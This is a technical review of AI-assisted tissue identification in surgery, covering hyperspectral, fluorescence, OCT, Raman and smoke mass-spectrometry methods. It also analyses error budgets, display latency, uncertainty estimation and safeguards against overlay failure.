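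Rare anatomy is even harder to study because a large collection may contain only a few examples. A bile duct that joins in an unusual place may look ordinary in the picture, and a network trained only on the common arrangement will tend to give it the common label. A model that uses the type and stage of the operation to predict what will appear, like de Jong and colleagues', should do better in typical patients but could make errors with more confidence in unusual ones. Cosma and colleagues found that few gallbladder studies report separate results for unusual anatomy, severe scarring or obesity, so surgeons usually have no accuracy figure that applies to such patients.

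## Telling tissue apart with other light and other sensors

Some tissues look alike in colour video because the camera records little about the light they reflect. Other sensors can pick up differences in blood, water, fat or chemical make-up. Of the methods below, only fluorescence is in routine use inside the body during robotic surgery. Researchers have tested most of the others in open surgery or on removed tissue.

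### Three numbers per pixel

A colour camera reduces the light from each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue. If *L(λ)* is the lamp's brightness at wavelength *λ*, *R(λ)* is the fraction of light that the tissue reflects and *Sₖ(λ)* is the sensor's sensitivity in channel *k*, the number for that channel is

cₖ = ∫ L(λ) R(λ) Sₖ(λ) dλ

The integral adds up the light over a broad band, so two tissues with different curves *R* can give the same three numbers. A segmentation network can still use texture and shape, but it can't recover the difference from a pixel's colour.

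Narrow-band imaging partly avoids this problem with little extra equipment. According to *Endoscopic multispectral imaging sensor systems for intraoperative tissue differentiation*, the technique lights the tissue with two or three narrow wavelength bands that reach different depths, which makes small blood vessels stand out.

### Hyperspectral imaging

A hyperspectral camera measures tens or hundreds of narrow bands of light at every pixel. The team first records a white target, *W*, and a dark image, *D*. Software then converts each reading *I* into a reflectance, R = (I − D)/(W − D), which removes most of the effect of the lamp and sensor.

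The resulting curve depends on what the tissue contains. Blood, water and fat absorb light, while the size, density and arrangement of cells and fibres affect how it scatters, according to Witteveen, Mooij and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on the current state of hyperspectral/multispectral imaging for minimally invasive surgery*. Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorbs differently when it carries oxygen. A simple model of the absorbance *A* is

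A(λ) = d[ε₁(λ)c₁ + ε₂(λ)c₂] + s

Here *c₁* and *c₂* are the concentrations of haemoglobin with and without oxygen, *ε₁* and *ε₂* are how strongly each form absorbs light, *d* is the distance the light travels through the tissue, and *s* is the loss from scattering. Measurements at several wavelengths give enough equations to estimate the oxygen saturation, c₁/(c₁ + c₂), because the unknown *d* cancels in the ratio.

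To identify a tissue, software compares the whole curve with known examples. One measure treats two spectra as lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates the angle between them:

θ = arccos(a·b / (|a||b|))

The angle does not depend on overall brightness, so moving the lamp closer has little effect on it. Neural networks can learn subtler differences and combine the spectrum of each pixel with the texture around it.

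EX-MACHYNA was the first trial to test this on abdominal organs in patients at more than one hospital. *Surgical optomics* (Bannone, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports on 169 patients, 73 in Strasbourg and 96 in Verona, who underwent elective open abdominal surgery, without a robot, between September 2020 and June 2021. The researchers labelled 13 kinds of tissue, trained networks on 585 images from 127 patients and tested them on 181 images from the other 42.

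The network correctly identified 100% of skin and 97% of liver. The median Dice score was above 0.80 for ten tissue classes. It did worse on tissues that are similar or touch each other, confusing the omentum with the mesentery (two fatty folds in the abdomen) in 32% of cases and the liver with its ligament in 22%. These results come from the most favourable of the trial's tests, in which the training and test sets each included patients from both hospitals, so the figures are probably too high for a new hospital.

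The EX-MACHYNA trial involved open surgery and its labels were organs, although Leszczyńska and colleagues list it among studies of robotic cancer surgery and describe the system as separating malignant from benign tissue. The trial team drew the labels on ordinary colour images made from the hyperspectral data. The scores therefore measure how well the network agrees with people looking at colour images, and are a poor test of whether the extra bands reveal anything a surgeon can't already see.

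### When a loss of blood looks like a different organ

Haemoglobin strongly affects the spectrum, so an organ that loses its blood supply can start to look like a different tissue. In a partial nephrectomy, the surgeon often clamps the kidney's artery before cutting out the tumour. A network trained on healthy kidneys might therefore fail when the cutting begins.

Sellner, Studier-Fischer and colleagues, in *Xeno-learning*, studied the problem with 14,013 hyperspectral images from 230 patients and from pigs and rats. Their network reached an average Dice score of 0.78 on human tissue with a normal blood supply. In all three species, a kidney with a poor supply reflected relatively less light around 750 nm, where haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs strongly. Recognition tended to worsen as oxygen saturation fell, but the decline was major only for the kidney.

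Researchers can't cut off a patient's blood supply to collect training images, but they can do so in anaesthetised animals. Networks trained on pigs scored 43% lower on people than on pigs, and adding animal images to the human training set brought no improvement. However, poor blood supply changed the spectrum in a similar way across species. Sellner and colleagues therefore took pairs of animal spectra, *p* with a normal supply and *m* with a poor one, and found the matrix *W* and shift *b* that made *Wp* + *b* as close as possible to *m*. They then applied the same *W* and *b* to healthy human spectra to create artificial examples of human tissue short of blood.

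After training on these examples, the network recognised human kidneys it had missed before. The method treats each pixel separately and allows only linear changes, so it can't reproduce changes in texture, such as swelling or scarring.

Dye causes a similar failure. In the preprint, Sellner and colleagues (2024) tested networks on animals that had received indocyanine green, a dye that surgeons use to see blood flow. Correcting for the dye raised the Dice score for pig liver by 0.96, so the uncorrected score must have been close to zero. The team had no images of patients with the dye, so it would be unwise to trust hyperspectral tissue labels after an injection until someone tests the correction in people.

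### Finding a tumour that looks like healthy brain

Low-grade gliomas are slow-growing brain tumours that closely resemble the brain around them, so they are a good test of whether extra wavelengths help. *AI-Enhanced Hyperspectral Imaging for Intraoperative Detection of Low-Grade Glioma* (Willems, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares a 104-band camera attached to an operating microscope with the microscope's colour camera. It reports results for 16 patients who had open brain surgery without a robot.

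They scored the models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random tumour patch gets a higher tumour score than a random healthy patch. Guessing gives 50%. The median AUC was 74.5% for the best hyperspectral network and 64.0% for colour images. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the hyperspectral network found a median of 70% of the tumour patches, compared with 55% for colour.

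This is better evidence than EX-MACHYNA provides, because both models used data from the same places in the same patients and biopsies supported some of the labels. But the comparison favours the hyperspectral camera, because Willems and colleagues used the hyperspectral data to remove the patches with the most mixed spectra. They also excluded blood, vessels, reflections and patches that straddled the edge of a tumour, although the edge is where a surgeon most needs help. Each scan took 120 seconds, too long to follow the surgeon's work.

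The choice of reference labels can make the task look easier than it is. In Willems and colleagues' data, the average spectra of healthy tissue and tumour differed by an angle of only 0.9 degrees. In HELICoiD, an older public collection, the difference for low-grade gliomas was 4.9 degrees. The two datasets used different cameras and patients, but they were also labelled differently. The HELICoiD team marked a few clear examples and then gave the same label to pixels with similar spectra, which increases the spectral difference between the groups. A classifier tested on such labels is partly reproducing the rule used to assign them.

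### Getting the camera through a keyhole

Hyperspectral cameras have to trade detail for speed. A line-scanning camera splits the light from one thin strip at a time and sweeps across the tissue. A spectral-scanning camera photographs the whole scene through one filter after another. A snapshot camera has tiny filters over its sensor, so it captures all its bands in one exposure, but each pixel receives only one band.

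Witteveen and colleagues list laparoscopic line scanners that need five or six seconds to capture an image in about 100 bands, and a snapshot system that captures 25 images a second in 16 bands. Breathing or a moving instrument can spoil a slow scan, because the bands at one pixel may come from different pieces of tissue. Most patient studies have been in open surgery, which *Hyperspectral abdominal laparoscopy with real-time quantitative tissue oxygenation imaging*, a study in live pigs, attributes to bulky, slow cameras.

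HyperSnap, from the London company Hypervision Surgical, now works at video speed through a rigid laparoscope. Its snapshot camera sits outside the body, and a neural network fills in the spectral bands that each pixel did not record. The FDA cleared it in June 2025 to show the oxygen saturation of surface tissue beside the normal picture. It doesn't identify tissue types, and according to the clearance, the clinical value of its measurements has not been demonstrated in disease. An oxygen map could still help a surgeon choose where to divide the bowel, a decision that *Intraoperative Hyperspectral Imaging for Perfusion Assessment and Emerging Decision Support* describes as relying heavily on visual judgement.

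Witteveen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers, none of which reported a large clinical trial. They left out robotic systems because the manufacturers keep the designs closed. Closed designs may be a bigger barrier than the optics, since an outside company can clip a camera onto an ordinary laparoscope but needs the manufacturer's cooperation to put a new sensor into a robot's stereo endoscope.

### Fluorescence

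A fluorescent dye absorbs light of one colour and gives off light of a longer wavelength. The camera blocks the first colour and records the second, so the dye appears bright against a dark background. Indocyanine green absorbs and emits near-infrared light, which passes through several millimetres of tissue. The da Vinci's Firefly camera mode shows the glow in the surgeon's console.

The dye marks different tissue depending on where and when the team injects it. When injected into a vein, it first shows which tissue has a blood supply. The liver then passes it into the bile, which makes the bile ducts glow. Dye injected near a tumour drains to the lymph nodes. Some tumours also take up or retain the dye differently from surrounding tissue, but it does not bind specifically to cancer.

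Tumour-targeted dyes are more selective. Pafolacianine, for example, attaches to folate receptors, which are plentiful on many ovarian and lung cancers. Another drug, 5-aminolevulinic acid, has no colour of its own, but aggressive brain tumours convert it into a fluorescent substance. As Willems and colleagues note, it is much less useful for low-grade gliomas, most of which don't fluoresce.

Tissue other than the surgeon's target can also glow. Indocyanine green leaks from inflamed vessels, and it spills onto nearby tissue if the surgeon cuts a duct or vessel that contains it. Some immune cells carry a form of the folate receptor, so an inflamed lymph node can glow without containing cancer. Timing also matters because the liver clears indocyanine green from the blood within minutes.

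Depth can also mislead. In a simple model, the recorded brightness is

F = kCe^(−μz)

where *C* is the amount of dye, *z* is its depth, *μ* is how strongly the tissue above weakens the light, and *k* covers the lamp and camera. If the overlying tissue halves the signal every 2 mm, a duct 4 mm down needs four times as much dye to look as bright as one on the surface. A dark area may therefore contain a duct that is simply too deep.

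AI can help by analysing the spectrum of the fluorescence as well as its brightness. SPIE's *Machine learning combines with multispectral infrared imaging to guide cancer surgery* (2023) describes models trained on this spectrum that found tumour boundaries more accurately than fluorescence guidance alone. Software can also use the fluorescence as a landmark for aligning a 3D model, as Amparore's group did.

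Software can also imitate the look of fluorescence. Leszczyńska and colleagues describe a study of 17 patients in which Chen's team built a network to mark the ureters in a "fluorescence-like" way during robotic bladder removal. The network needs no dye, but it has the same weaknesses as any other network that labels colour video. A surgeon used to real fluorescence might reasonably assume that the colour shows something physically present in the tissue, so the screen should make it obvious that the fluorescence is simulated.

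### Optical coherence tomography and the Claire trial

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) resembles ultrasound but uses light. The device splits a near-infrared beam, sends one part into the tissue and the other along a path of known length, and recombines them. The interference between the two shows how deep each reflection came from. Scanning the beam across the surface builds up a 3D image of the top layer of tissue.

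Claire, an imaging machine from the Toronto company Perimeter Medical Imaging AI, uses optical coherence tomography (OCT) to examine breast tissue removed in a lumpectomy, an operation to take out a tumour and a rim of healthy tissue. If cancer reaches or comes too close to the edge of this tissue, doctors call it a positive margin, and the patient often needs a second operation. The surgeon places the tissue on a window in the machine, which scans up to 2 mm deep. A neural network marks suspicious areas, and the surgeon decides whether to cut another slice, called a shave, from the matching side of the cavity.

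The US approved Claire on 3 March 2026. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2026), surgeons in the trial first completed a normal lumpectomy, including their usual X-rays or other checks, and then used Claire to look for anything they had missed. Of 206 patients, 35 had a positive margin before Claire was used and 28 did afterwards. Claire therefore helped clear the margins of seven patients, or 3.4%, against a target of more than 1%.

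The trial had a randomised control group, but the main analysis compared each patient only with herself. This is a weakness because removing more tissue will sometimes remove leftover cancer even if the surgeon chooses where to cut at random. Surgeons using Claire judged 121 margins suspicious, of which 16 were positive and 105 were not. About 4.9% of all the margins were positive, so picking 121 at random would have found about six. By this rough check, Claire did add information.

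| Who or what judged the final margins | Positive margins found, out of 65 | Clean margins wrongly flagged, out of 1,265 |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons using Claire | 16 | 105 |
| Software alone, lower threshold | 55 | 915 |
| Software alone, higher threshold | 28 | 360 |

The surgeons' accuracy was 88.1%, lower than the roughly 95% they would have scored by calling every margin clean. They found only 24.6% of the positive margins (their sensitivity). These were hard cases, since the surgeons had already missed them once. The software at its lower threshold still flagged 55 of the 65 positive margins, but it also flagged 72% of the clean ones. The surgeons therefore had good reason to dismiss most of its marks, but they also dismissed many correct ones.

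Claire placed a modest burden on patients. About a third (67 of 206) had at least one unnecessary shave because of it, nearly ten such patients for every one it cleared. The extra shaves averaged 2.8 cm³ per patient, or 4% of the tissue removed, and the trial recorded no complications from the device. Nineteen patients, or 9.2%, still had a second lumpectomy. Targeted Oncology's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval to AI-Enabled System for Breast Cancer Margin Assessment* (2026) puts the US rate of repeat operations at about 20%, but the difference can't be credited to Claire, because rates vary widely between hospitals and the trial's main analysis did not address it.

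Pathology, the reference standard, is also imperfect. Pathologists look at thin slices that make up less than 1% of the removed tissue. In at least six patients, the extra shave contained cancer even though the pathologist had called the previous margin clean. The trial counted these shaves as false positives.

### Raman imaging and surgical smoke

Raman methods identify tissue by the vibrations of its molecules. When a laser hits tissue, nearly all the scattered light keeps its original wavelength, but a tiny fraction loses energy to a vibrating chemical bond and returns at a longer wavelength. The shift, measured as 1/λ₀ − 1/λ₁, where λ₀ is the laser's wavelength and λ₁ is the returning light's, identifies the bond. For example, light from a 785 nm laser returns at about 886 nm after exciting a carbon–hydrogen vibration at 1,450 cm⁻¹. Fat and protein produce different patterns of shifts,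 and cancer changes the mixture of these molecules in tissue.

The Raman signal is so weak that a simple probe has to collect light from one spot at a time. Stimulated Raman imaging strengthens it with a second laser, tuned so that the difference in frequency between the two beams matches the vibration. Stimulated Raman histology uses this method to make a microscope image of a fresh sample, then colours it to resemble a pathologist's stained slide. The process takes minutes and avoids the freezing and cutting that a conventional quick test requires. A neural network can then be used to check the image for cancer.

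Leszczyńska and colleagues report that Mannas's team tried this on surgical margins during prostate removal. They say it gave results in near real time with accuracy comparable to standard pathology, but they give no figures. Even a perfect reading would cover only the sample, so the surgeon still has to choose where to take it. If a prostate were a sphere 4.5 cm across, its surface would be about 64 cm², and a sample 5 mm square would cover about 0.4% of it.

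Mass spectrometry can analyse the smoke that an electrosurgical knife makes as it burns through tissue. A tube carries the smoke to the spectrometer, which sorts charged molecules by their mass-to-charge ratio. Many of these molecules are fats from cell membranes, and the mix of fats differs between tissues and often between cancerous and healthy tissue. Software compares the pattern with those of samples that pathologists have already identified, and classifies the tissue within a few seconds.

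The accuracy depends on that library and on how pure the smoke is. Smoke from the edge of a tumour contains molecules from both sides, and in keyhole surgery old smoke can linger in the closed abdomen and mix with the new. Even a short delay matters, because a blade moving at 5 mm a second would be 10 mm past the sampled tissue if the result took two seconds. The method identifies only tissue that the knife has already burned, so it can help the surgeon correct a cut but can't prevent the first contact with a nerve or duct.

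### Inside the body or beside the table

The values below are typical and vary with the tissue and equipment.

| Method | Depth | Time to a result | Area covered | Usual reference | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral imaging | Surface to a few millimetres | Video speed to 2 minutes | Whole camera view | Surgeon's outlines, sometimes with biopsies | Inside the body; mostly open surgery so far |
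| Fluorescence | Several millimetres with near-infrared dyes | Video speed once the dye has arrived | Whole camera view | Pathology for tumours | Inside the body, including robotic surgery |
| OCT (Claire) | 2 mm | About 5 seconds per square centimetre in a quick scan | Up to 8.7 cm across | Pathology of the margins | Removed tissue |
| Stimulated Raman histology | A thin layer of the sample | Minutes | A few millimetres | Pathology slides | Removed tissue |
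| Mass spectrometry of smoke | Only the tissue that burns | Seconds | The knife's path | Library of samples labelled by pathologists | Smoke drawn from the operative field |

Methods for scanning removed tissue also work in robotic surgery, because an assistant can take the specimen out and scan it beside the operating table. Their drawback is that the surgeon must then match any suspicious area on the specimen to the right place in the patient. In a lumpectomy, the surgeon can mark the sides of the lump and return to the matching wall of the cavity. This is harder after a prostate removal, because the surrounding tissue has shifted and leftover cancer may be only a few millimetres from the nerves that control erections.

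## Combined errors, delay and self-reported uncertainty

An overlay that marks a tumour inside a kidney contains an error from every step that produced it, and it is slightly out of date by the time the surgeon sees it. With typical figures for these errors and the delay, the overlay is about 6 mm out of place while the tissue is moving. Software can estimate how reliable its own output is, but in surgical tests from 2026 these estimates missed many mistakes, and stricter settings led to frequent false alarms or very little useful output.

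### Adding up the errors

Suppose a system has typical errors of 1.3 mm in depth, 3 mm in registration and 2 mm in the outline of the tumour on the scan. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1.3² + 3² + 2²) = √14.69 ≈ 3.8 mm

Registration is the largest source of error, so reducing it lowers the total most. Halving the registration error would lower the total to 2.8 mm, while halving the depth error would lower it only to 3.7 mm. The total is a typical value, so some errors will be larger. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are equally large in every direction, about four in ten exceed 3.8 mm and one in 20 exceeds 6.2 mm.

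This calculation underestimates the total error when errors share a cause. For example, an error in depth also shifts a scan that the software fits to the reconstructed surface. The total rises to 5.2 mm if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, and to 6.3 mm if all three errors always point the same way.

Some errors, such as a slightly wrong lens calibration, can shift the overlay in the same direction in every frame. Averaging over many frames reduces jitter but does not remove this offset, and a surgeon could easily mistake the steady overlay for an accurate one.

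Nasiri, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Image-based Robotic Assistance and Guidance Environment (MIRAGE)*, measured several of these errors separately on plastic models, using four versions of the da Vinci. The misfit at the registration markers averaged 0.9 mm on the da Vinci Xi, and the error of the stereo surface was 1.8 to 2.3 mm with the better of two depth networks. The team acknowledges that neither figure is the error at a hidden target and plans tests with independent targets.

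Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) write in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* that robots in bone and brain surgery typically carry out a plan without an independent check of the registration. An unnoticed registration error therefore becomes an error in the position of the instrument or implant. Automatic checks have not solved this problem. Cho and colleagues describe an automatic check for aligning 2D images with 3D scans that failed in more than 6% of cases.

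### How delay moves the overlay

If a surgeon pulls a vessel sideways at 30 mm a second and the overlay is 150 milliseconds (ms) old, the software draws the vessel 4.5 mm behind its true place:

30 mm/s × 0.15 s = 4.5 mm

Breathing causes a smaller error. A kidney that moves 10 mm up and down 15 times a minute reaches a top speed of about 8 mm a second, which gives an error of 1.2 mm for the same delay. During the faster pull, the 4.5 mm delay error and the earlier 3.8 mm error combine to about 5.9 mm, assuming they are independent. The delay error disappears when the tissue stops moving, so a surgeon can remove it by pausing briefly.

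Software can also line up the overlay by holding back each video frame until its overlay is ready. The surgeon then sees everything late, including the instruments, which makes them harder to steer. Showing each frame immediately avoids this delay but lets the overlay lag behind the tissue. This is probably safer, because the surgeon needs the video to operate and can ignore the overlay.

The delay starts when the scene changes and ends when the change appears on the display. The camera records and processes the frame, and a capture card transfers it to the computer. The software often waits for a free processor, then runs its networks and draws the overlay, and the display refreshes. *TeleMultiStream* (2026), a paper on remote control of non-surgical robots, calls the whole interval glass-to-glass latency. Software timers leave out the time the camera takes to deliver a frame and the time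 the display takes to show it, so the full delay has to be measured optically from outside the system.

These hidden delays can be longer than the AI's processing time. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Augmented Reality in Robotic Surgery* (2022), researchers put a tablet showing the time in front of a research da Vinci's endoscope and compared it with the picture on a computer screen. Capture and display took 161 ms on average, not counting the time needed to compute an overlay. *Navigate Biopsy with Ultrasound under Augmented Reality Device* (2024) reports a total delay of 122 ms for sending simulated ultrasound images to a headset, without a robot. The new software and headset accounted for only 16 ms of that.

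By comparison, the AI in *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* took 32 ms to process each frame during non-robotic stomach operations on 15 patients. No surgeon reported a noticeable delay, but the 32 ms covers only processing. On the research da Vinci, the same software would bring the total delay to roughly 193 ms, which corresponds to 5.8 mm of movement at 30 mm a second.

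Many published figures are incomplete in this way:

- The 38 ms in *AI-based single-shot structured-light depth reconstruction for real-time laparoscopic surgical guidance* (2026) is for the depth network alone.
- *Augmenting Real-time Visualization in Minimally Invasive Surgery with Particle Filtering* (2026) reports 26 ms per frame for a complete overlay program, but the program recalculates depth only on every fourth frame. The depth can therefore be about 80 ms older than the picture.
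- Nasiri and colleagues give 16.7 ms for their overlay, which is simply the time between frames at 60 frames a second. Their faster depth network takes about 200 ms for each pair of images.

Margue and colleagues say that their kidney overlay still needs a formal measurement of the full delay.

Average delays also don't show how slow the slowest frames are. In *TransGHOST*, Nataraj, Sogabe and colleagues (2026) tested software that uses earlier frames to show the tissue behind an instrument. On video of non-robotic cataract surgery in dogs, the median delay was 52 ms, but one frame in 20 took longer than 86 ms. At a speed of 30 mm a second, the median delay produces an error of 1.6 mm, and those slower frames produce errors of at least 2.6 mm. Both 52 ms and 86 ms are below the 100 ms that the team treats as the limit for live guidance.

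### Estimating reliability during the operation

Software can't check its output against the ground truth during an operation, so it has to estimate its reliability indirectly. The main methods for doing this offer quite different guarantees.

| Method | What it measures | What it guarantees | What can go wrong in surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | How often a given score is right | Correct scores on average, for images like those used to adjust them | Bleeding or a new camera can change the error rate without changing the scores |
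| Disagreement between models | How much several masks differ | No fixed error rate | Models trained on the same videos can make the same mistake |
| Detection of unfamiliar images | Distance from the training images | At most a chosen false-alarm rate on familiar images | Unusual anatomy can look ordinary |
| Conformal prediction | How large the errors were in earlier cases | A chosen average error rate over new cases | New patients may differ from the earlier ones |

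Calibration means that a model's stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. If a network gives many pixels a score of 0.8 for "tumour", about 80% of them should be tumour, as *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025) explains. To check this, developers sort the pixels into groups by score and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |aₖ − cₖ|

Group *k* contains *nₖ* of the *N* pixels, *cₖ* is its average score and *aₖ* is the share that really belongs to the structure.

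*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that deep networks, including U-Nets trained with a Dice loss, tend to be overconfident. A network calculates an unbounded number *z* for each pixel, which the software converts to a score between 0 and 1 with 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Temperature scaling, a simple correction, divides *z* by a temperature *T*, chosen on separate images, to move overconfident scores towards 0.5. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The mask at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same, so scaling makes the scores more realistic without correcting any mistakes.

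A low average calibration error can also hide poor calibration where it matters most, because for a small structure such as a nerve, the average mainly describes the background. In *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026), a study of brain tumours on MRI, uncertainty ranked wrong points above correct ones very well, yet the researchers concluded that developers must still check calibration in each part of the tumour. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) warns that uncertainty concentrates along the edges of structures. A nerve that the network has missed completely has no edge in the mask, so the software may report no uncertainty there.

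Developers can measure disagreement between predictions by training several networks from different random starting points, or by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). On breast ultrasound images, *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.030 with several networks and 0.037 with dropout. Five runs of 32 ms each would take 160 ms if done one after another.

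Software that detects unfamiliar images converts each frame into a list of numbers and compares it with those of the training images. *DBMF* (Yue, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison between images and text, and improved detection on endoscopic images by up to 25%. Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high for live video. If 5% of familiar frames trigger an alarm, video at 30 frames a second produces 90 false alarms a minute. Requiring several alarms in a row before alerting the surgeon would reduce false alarms but delay real warnings.

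### Confident mistakes on robotic video

Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, tested a separate monitor for a network that outlines instruments in recorded robotic surgery. The monitor combines the network's confidence with the mask's shape, the mask's change since the previous frame, and the image's brightness and sharpness. The researchers degraded the test frames, for example by blurring them or changing their brightness.

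On these degraded frames, the monitor distinguished failed masks from correct ones with an area under the curve of 0.946. A standard measure of the network's uncertainty scored 0.594, little better than guessing, so the network often reported low uncertainty for masks that had failed.

Choosing an alarm threshold was harder. With one threshold set to miss 10% of all failures, the monitor missed half of the failures in the most mildly degraded frames. Separate thresholds for each level of degradation fixed this but raised the false-alarm rate on degraded frames from 18% to 34%, and to 59% at the mildest level. To use them in a live operation, the software would also have to estimate how degraded the picture was. All the test frames came from three recordings, so the results may be quite different elsewhere.

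The monitor's advantage also depended on the network. With SAM2, the simple uncertainty measure did better than the monitor (0.988 versus 0.930). A company would need to test any such monitor with the exact network it will check.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses errors in earlier cases to set a margin for new ones. *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (2025) describes a simple version and includes tests on images of bowel polyps. The developer starts with *n* expert-outlined images that were not used in training. For each image, software widens the network's mask step by step until it covers a chosen share of the expert's outline, such as 95%, and records the amount of widening as the margin. It then sorts the *n* margins from smallest to largest and picks the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted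 failure rate.

With 99 images and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest margin. The widened mask will then cover at least 95% of the structure in at least 90% of new images, on average. This holds even for a poor network, which gets a wider margin. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) explains another version, which limits the average share of the structure that the mask misses.

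Setting a higher coverage target can leave more of a scan labelled as ambiguous. In a test on simulated scans, *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026) reports that a 95% target left 16.8% of the volume ambiguous, compared with 0.2% for an 80% target.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint statistics. *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (2025) relies on the same assumption to predict how instruments will move. The assumption can fail at a new hospital, or during bleeding if the earlier images showed little blood. Also, 99 similar frames from three patients cannot replace data from 99 patients. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average, and most of the failures may occur in the most difficult cases.

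In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) found this pattern in gallbladder surgery. Before clipping anything, the surgeon should reach the "critical view of safety". This means clearing the fat and fibrous tissue, separating the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and seeing exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. Their software either confirms this view or asks the surgeon to check again. They tested it on 300 recordings of non-robotic laparoscopic operations, each rated by three experts.

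The limit for the average rate of false confirmations was 10%. The software wrongly confirmed 25 of the 238 inadequate views (10.5%), just above the limit. But in 39 of these videos, one expert had accepted the view against the majority, and the software wrongly confirmed eight of them (21%). Such videos look more like adequate views than the clear failures do, so they tend to get higher scores.

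A stricter rule, which also limited errors among disputed videos, reduced false confirmations from eight to two, but the software then confirmed only 10% of adequate views in time, down from 35%. Under both rules, nearly half of all confirmations were wrong. This could happen because the 10% error limit applies only to the share of inadequate views that are confirmed, and inadequate views made up almost four-fifths of the videos. A surgeon who sees "confirmed" therefore can't use the limit to judge how often confirmations are right.

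Protecting a particular group of patients also requires enough cases from that group. Xiang and colleagues calculate that, at 90% certainty, the stricter method needs at least 22 cases for a 10% limit, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. Few hospitals could collect 230 videos of one rare bile duct variant.

### Margins, fading, warnings and switching off

When the estimated reliability is low, software can widen the area marked around a structure that the surgeon must avoid, but it should shrink an area marked as safe to cut. However, adding 6.2 mm on each side of a ureter 4 mm wide produces a band more than 16 mm wide, which could hide much of what the surgeon needs to see. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* describes a usability study in 13 laparoscopic liver operations in which surgeons preferred overlays that blocked less of the view. A margin is also little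 help if the software has labelled the wrong structure.

Fading the overlay keeps more tissue visible and can show that one side of the picture is less reliable than the other. Cho and colleagues describe such a display for simulated tumour removal. But a surgeon may mistake a faint colour for a deeper structure or overlook it against blood. Surgeons also don't always respond to displayed confidence as designers expect.

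A warning is most useful when the team can do something about the problem, such as wiping the lens or checking a tracking marker, so it should indicate the likely cause. Surgeons would probably learn to ignore warnings with false-alarm rates like those in Pham and colleagues' test.

Switching off the overlay is the best response when the software has lost track of where things are. If MIRAGE has no tracker reading close enough in time to a video frame, it classes the overlay as stale and either freezes or disables it. Freezing is worse because the outline stays on the screen while the tissue moves underneath it. Nataraj and colleagues' software leaves out individual pixels when no earlier frame supports them well enough, and it records the source of every pixel it fills in.

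### Why no colour doesn't mean safe tissue

An unmarked area may contain nothing important, or the software may have missed a structure, been unable to see it or stopped working. Suppose a ureter lies under the planned cut in 10% of cases and the software marks it in 70% of those. Even if the software never marks a ureter that isn't there, the chance of a ureter under an unmarked cut is

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) ≈ 3.2%

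That is about one unmarked cut in 31. If fat hides the ureter from the camera, the risk remains 10%.

The screen should therefore show whether the software found nothing, the view is too poor to analyse, or the overlay is off. A small, always-visible status sign would do this without covering the tissue. This matters especially for programs that turn their markings on and off automatically, such as EIRL Surgery LC.

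### Crashes, frozen images and network faults

The most important safeguard is an unaltered video feed. The hospital can split the camera signal before it reaches the AI computer and send one copy directly to the surgeon, so that a crash removes only the overlay. On the da Vinci, a display mode called TilePro can show extra pictures below the normal endoscope view. MIRAGE uses this mode for its output, but the surgeon has to look away from the main picture to use the guidance. A company that draws on the main picture instead should add a bypass that restores the plain video when the computer fails, and a control that lets the surgeon remove the overlay immediately.

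A frozen image can be harder to notice than a crash. If the whole picture freezes, the surgeon will see that the instruments on screen no longer respond, but a frozen overlay may look normal until the tissue moves. A separate program can compare each overlay's time stamp with a clock and remove any that are too old. After a restart, the software should also require a new registration check, because the patient or camera may have moved.

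Researchers have tested these faults much less than accuracy. Nasiri and colleagues list overlay-failure alerts, dropped frames and registration drift as subjects for future studies. Cosma and colleagues found that studies of gallbladder AI inconsistently report downtime, recovery after a blocked view, and what surgeons should do when the system fails.

Running the AI on a computer in the operating room avoids most network delays. In telesurgery, where the surgeon and patient are in different places, computing and communication delays add up. *Optical Computation-in-Communication enables low-latency, high-fidelity perception in telesurgery* (2025) warns that delays above 200 ms can endanger patients in procedures such as those inside blood vessels. If the connection fails, the software should remove the last overlay from the screen and show that the connection has failed.

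A security fault could be worse than a lost connection if it produces a plausible but false overlay. An attacker might alter the scan or the lens calibration file, and staff could cause the same problem by accidentally loading the wrong patient's scan. Digital signatures can reveal altered files, and the team can confirm the patient's identity and test the alignment on a visible landmark before relying on the overlay. If the software only displays information, a one-way video connection prevents a compromised AI computer from sending commands to the robot.

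## Testing in patients

Surgeons have used live tissue recognition on patients in several small studies, most of them without a robot. The software ran during operations without obviously disrupting the surgery, but no study has shown that it prevents injuries. Showing that would require a trial with thousands of patients.

### From image scores to routine use

A good Dice score helps a patient only if the overlay reaches the screen in time and the surgeon learns something from it and acts in a way that prevents harm. Simulated surgery can show whether surgeons work differently with the overlay. The first operations on patients show whether the system works with a hospital's own equipment and staff. Only a comparison with ordinary surgery can show whether patients do better, and some harms are so rare that they appear only in routine use.

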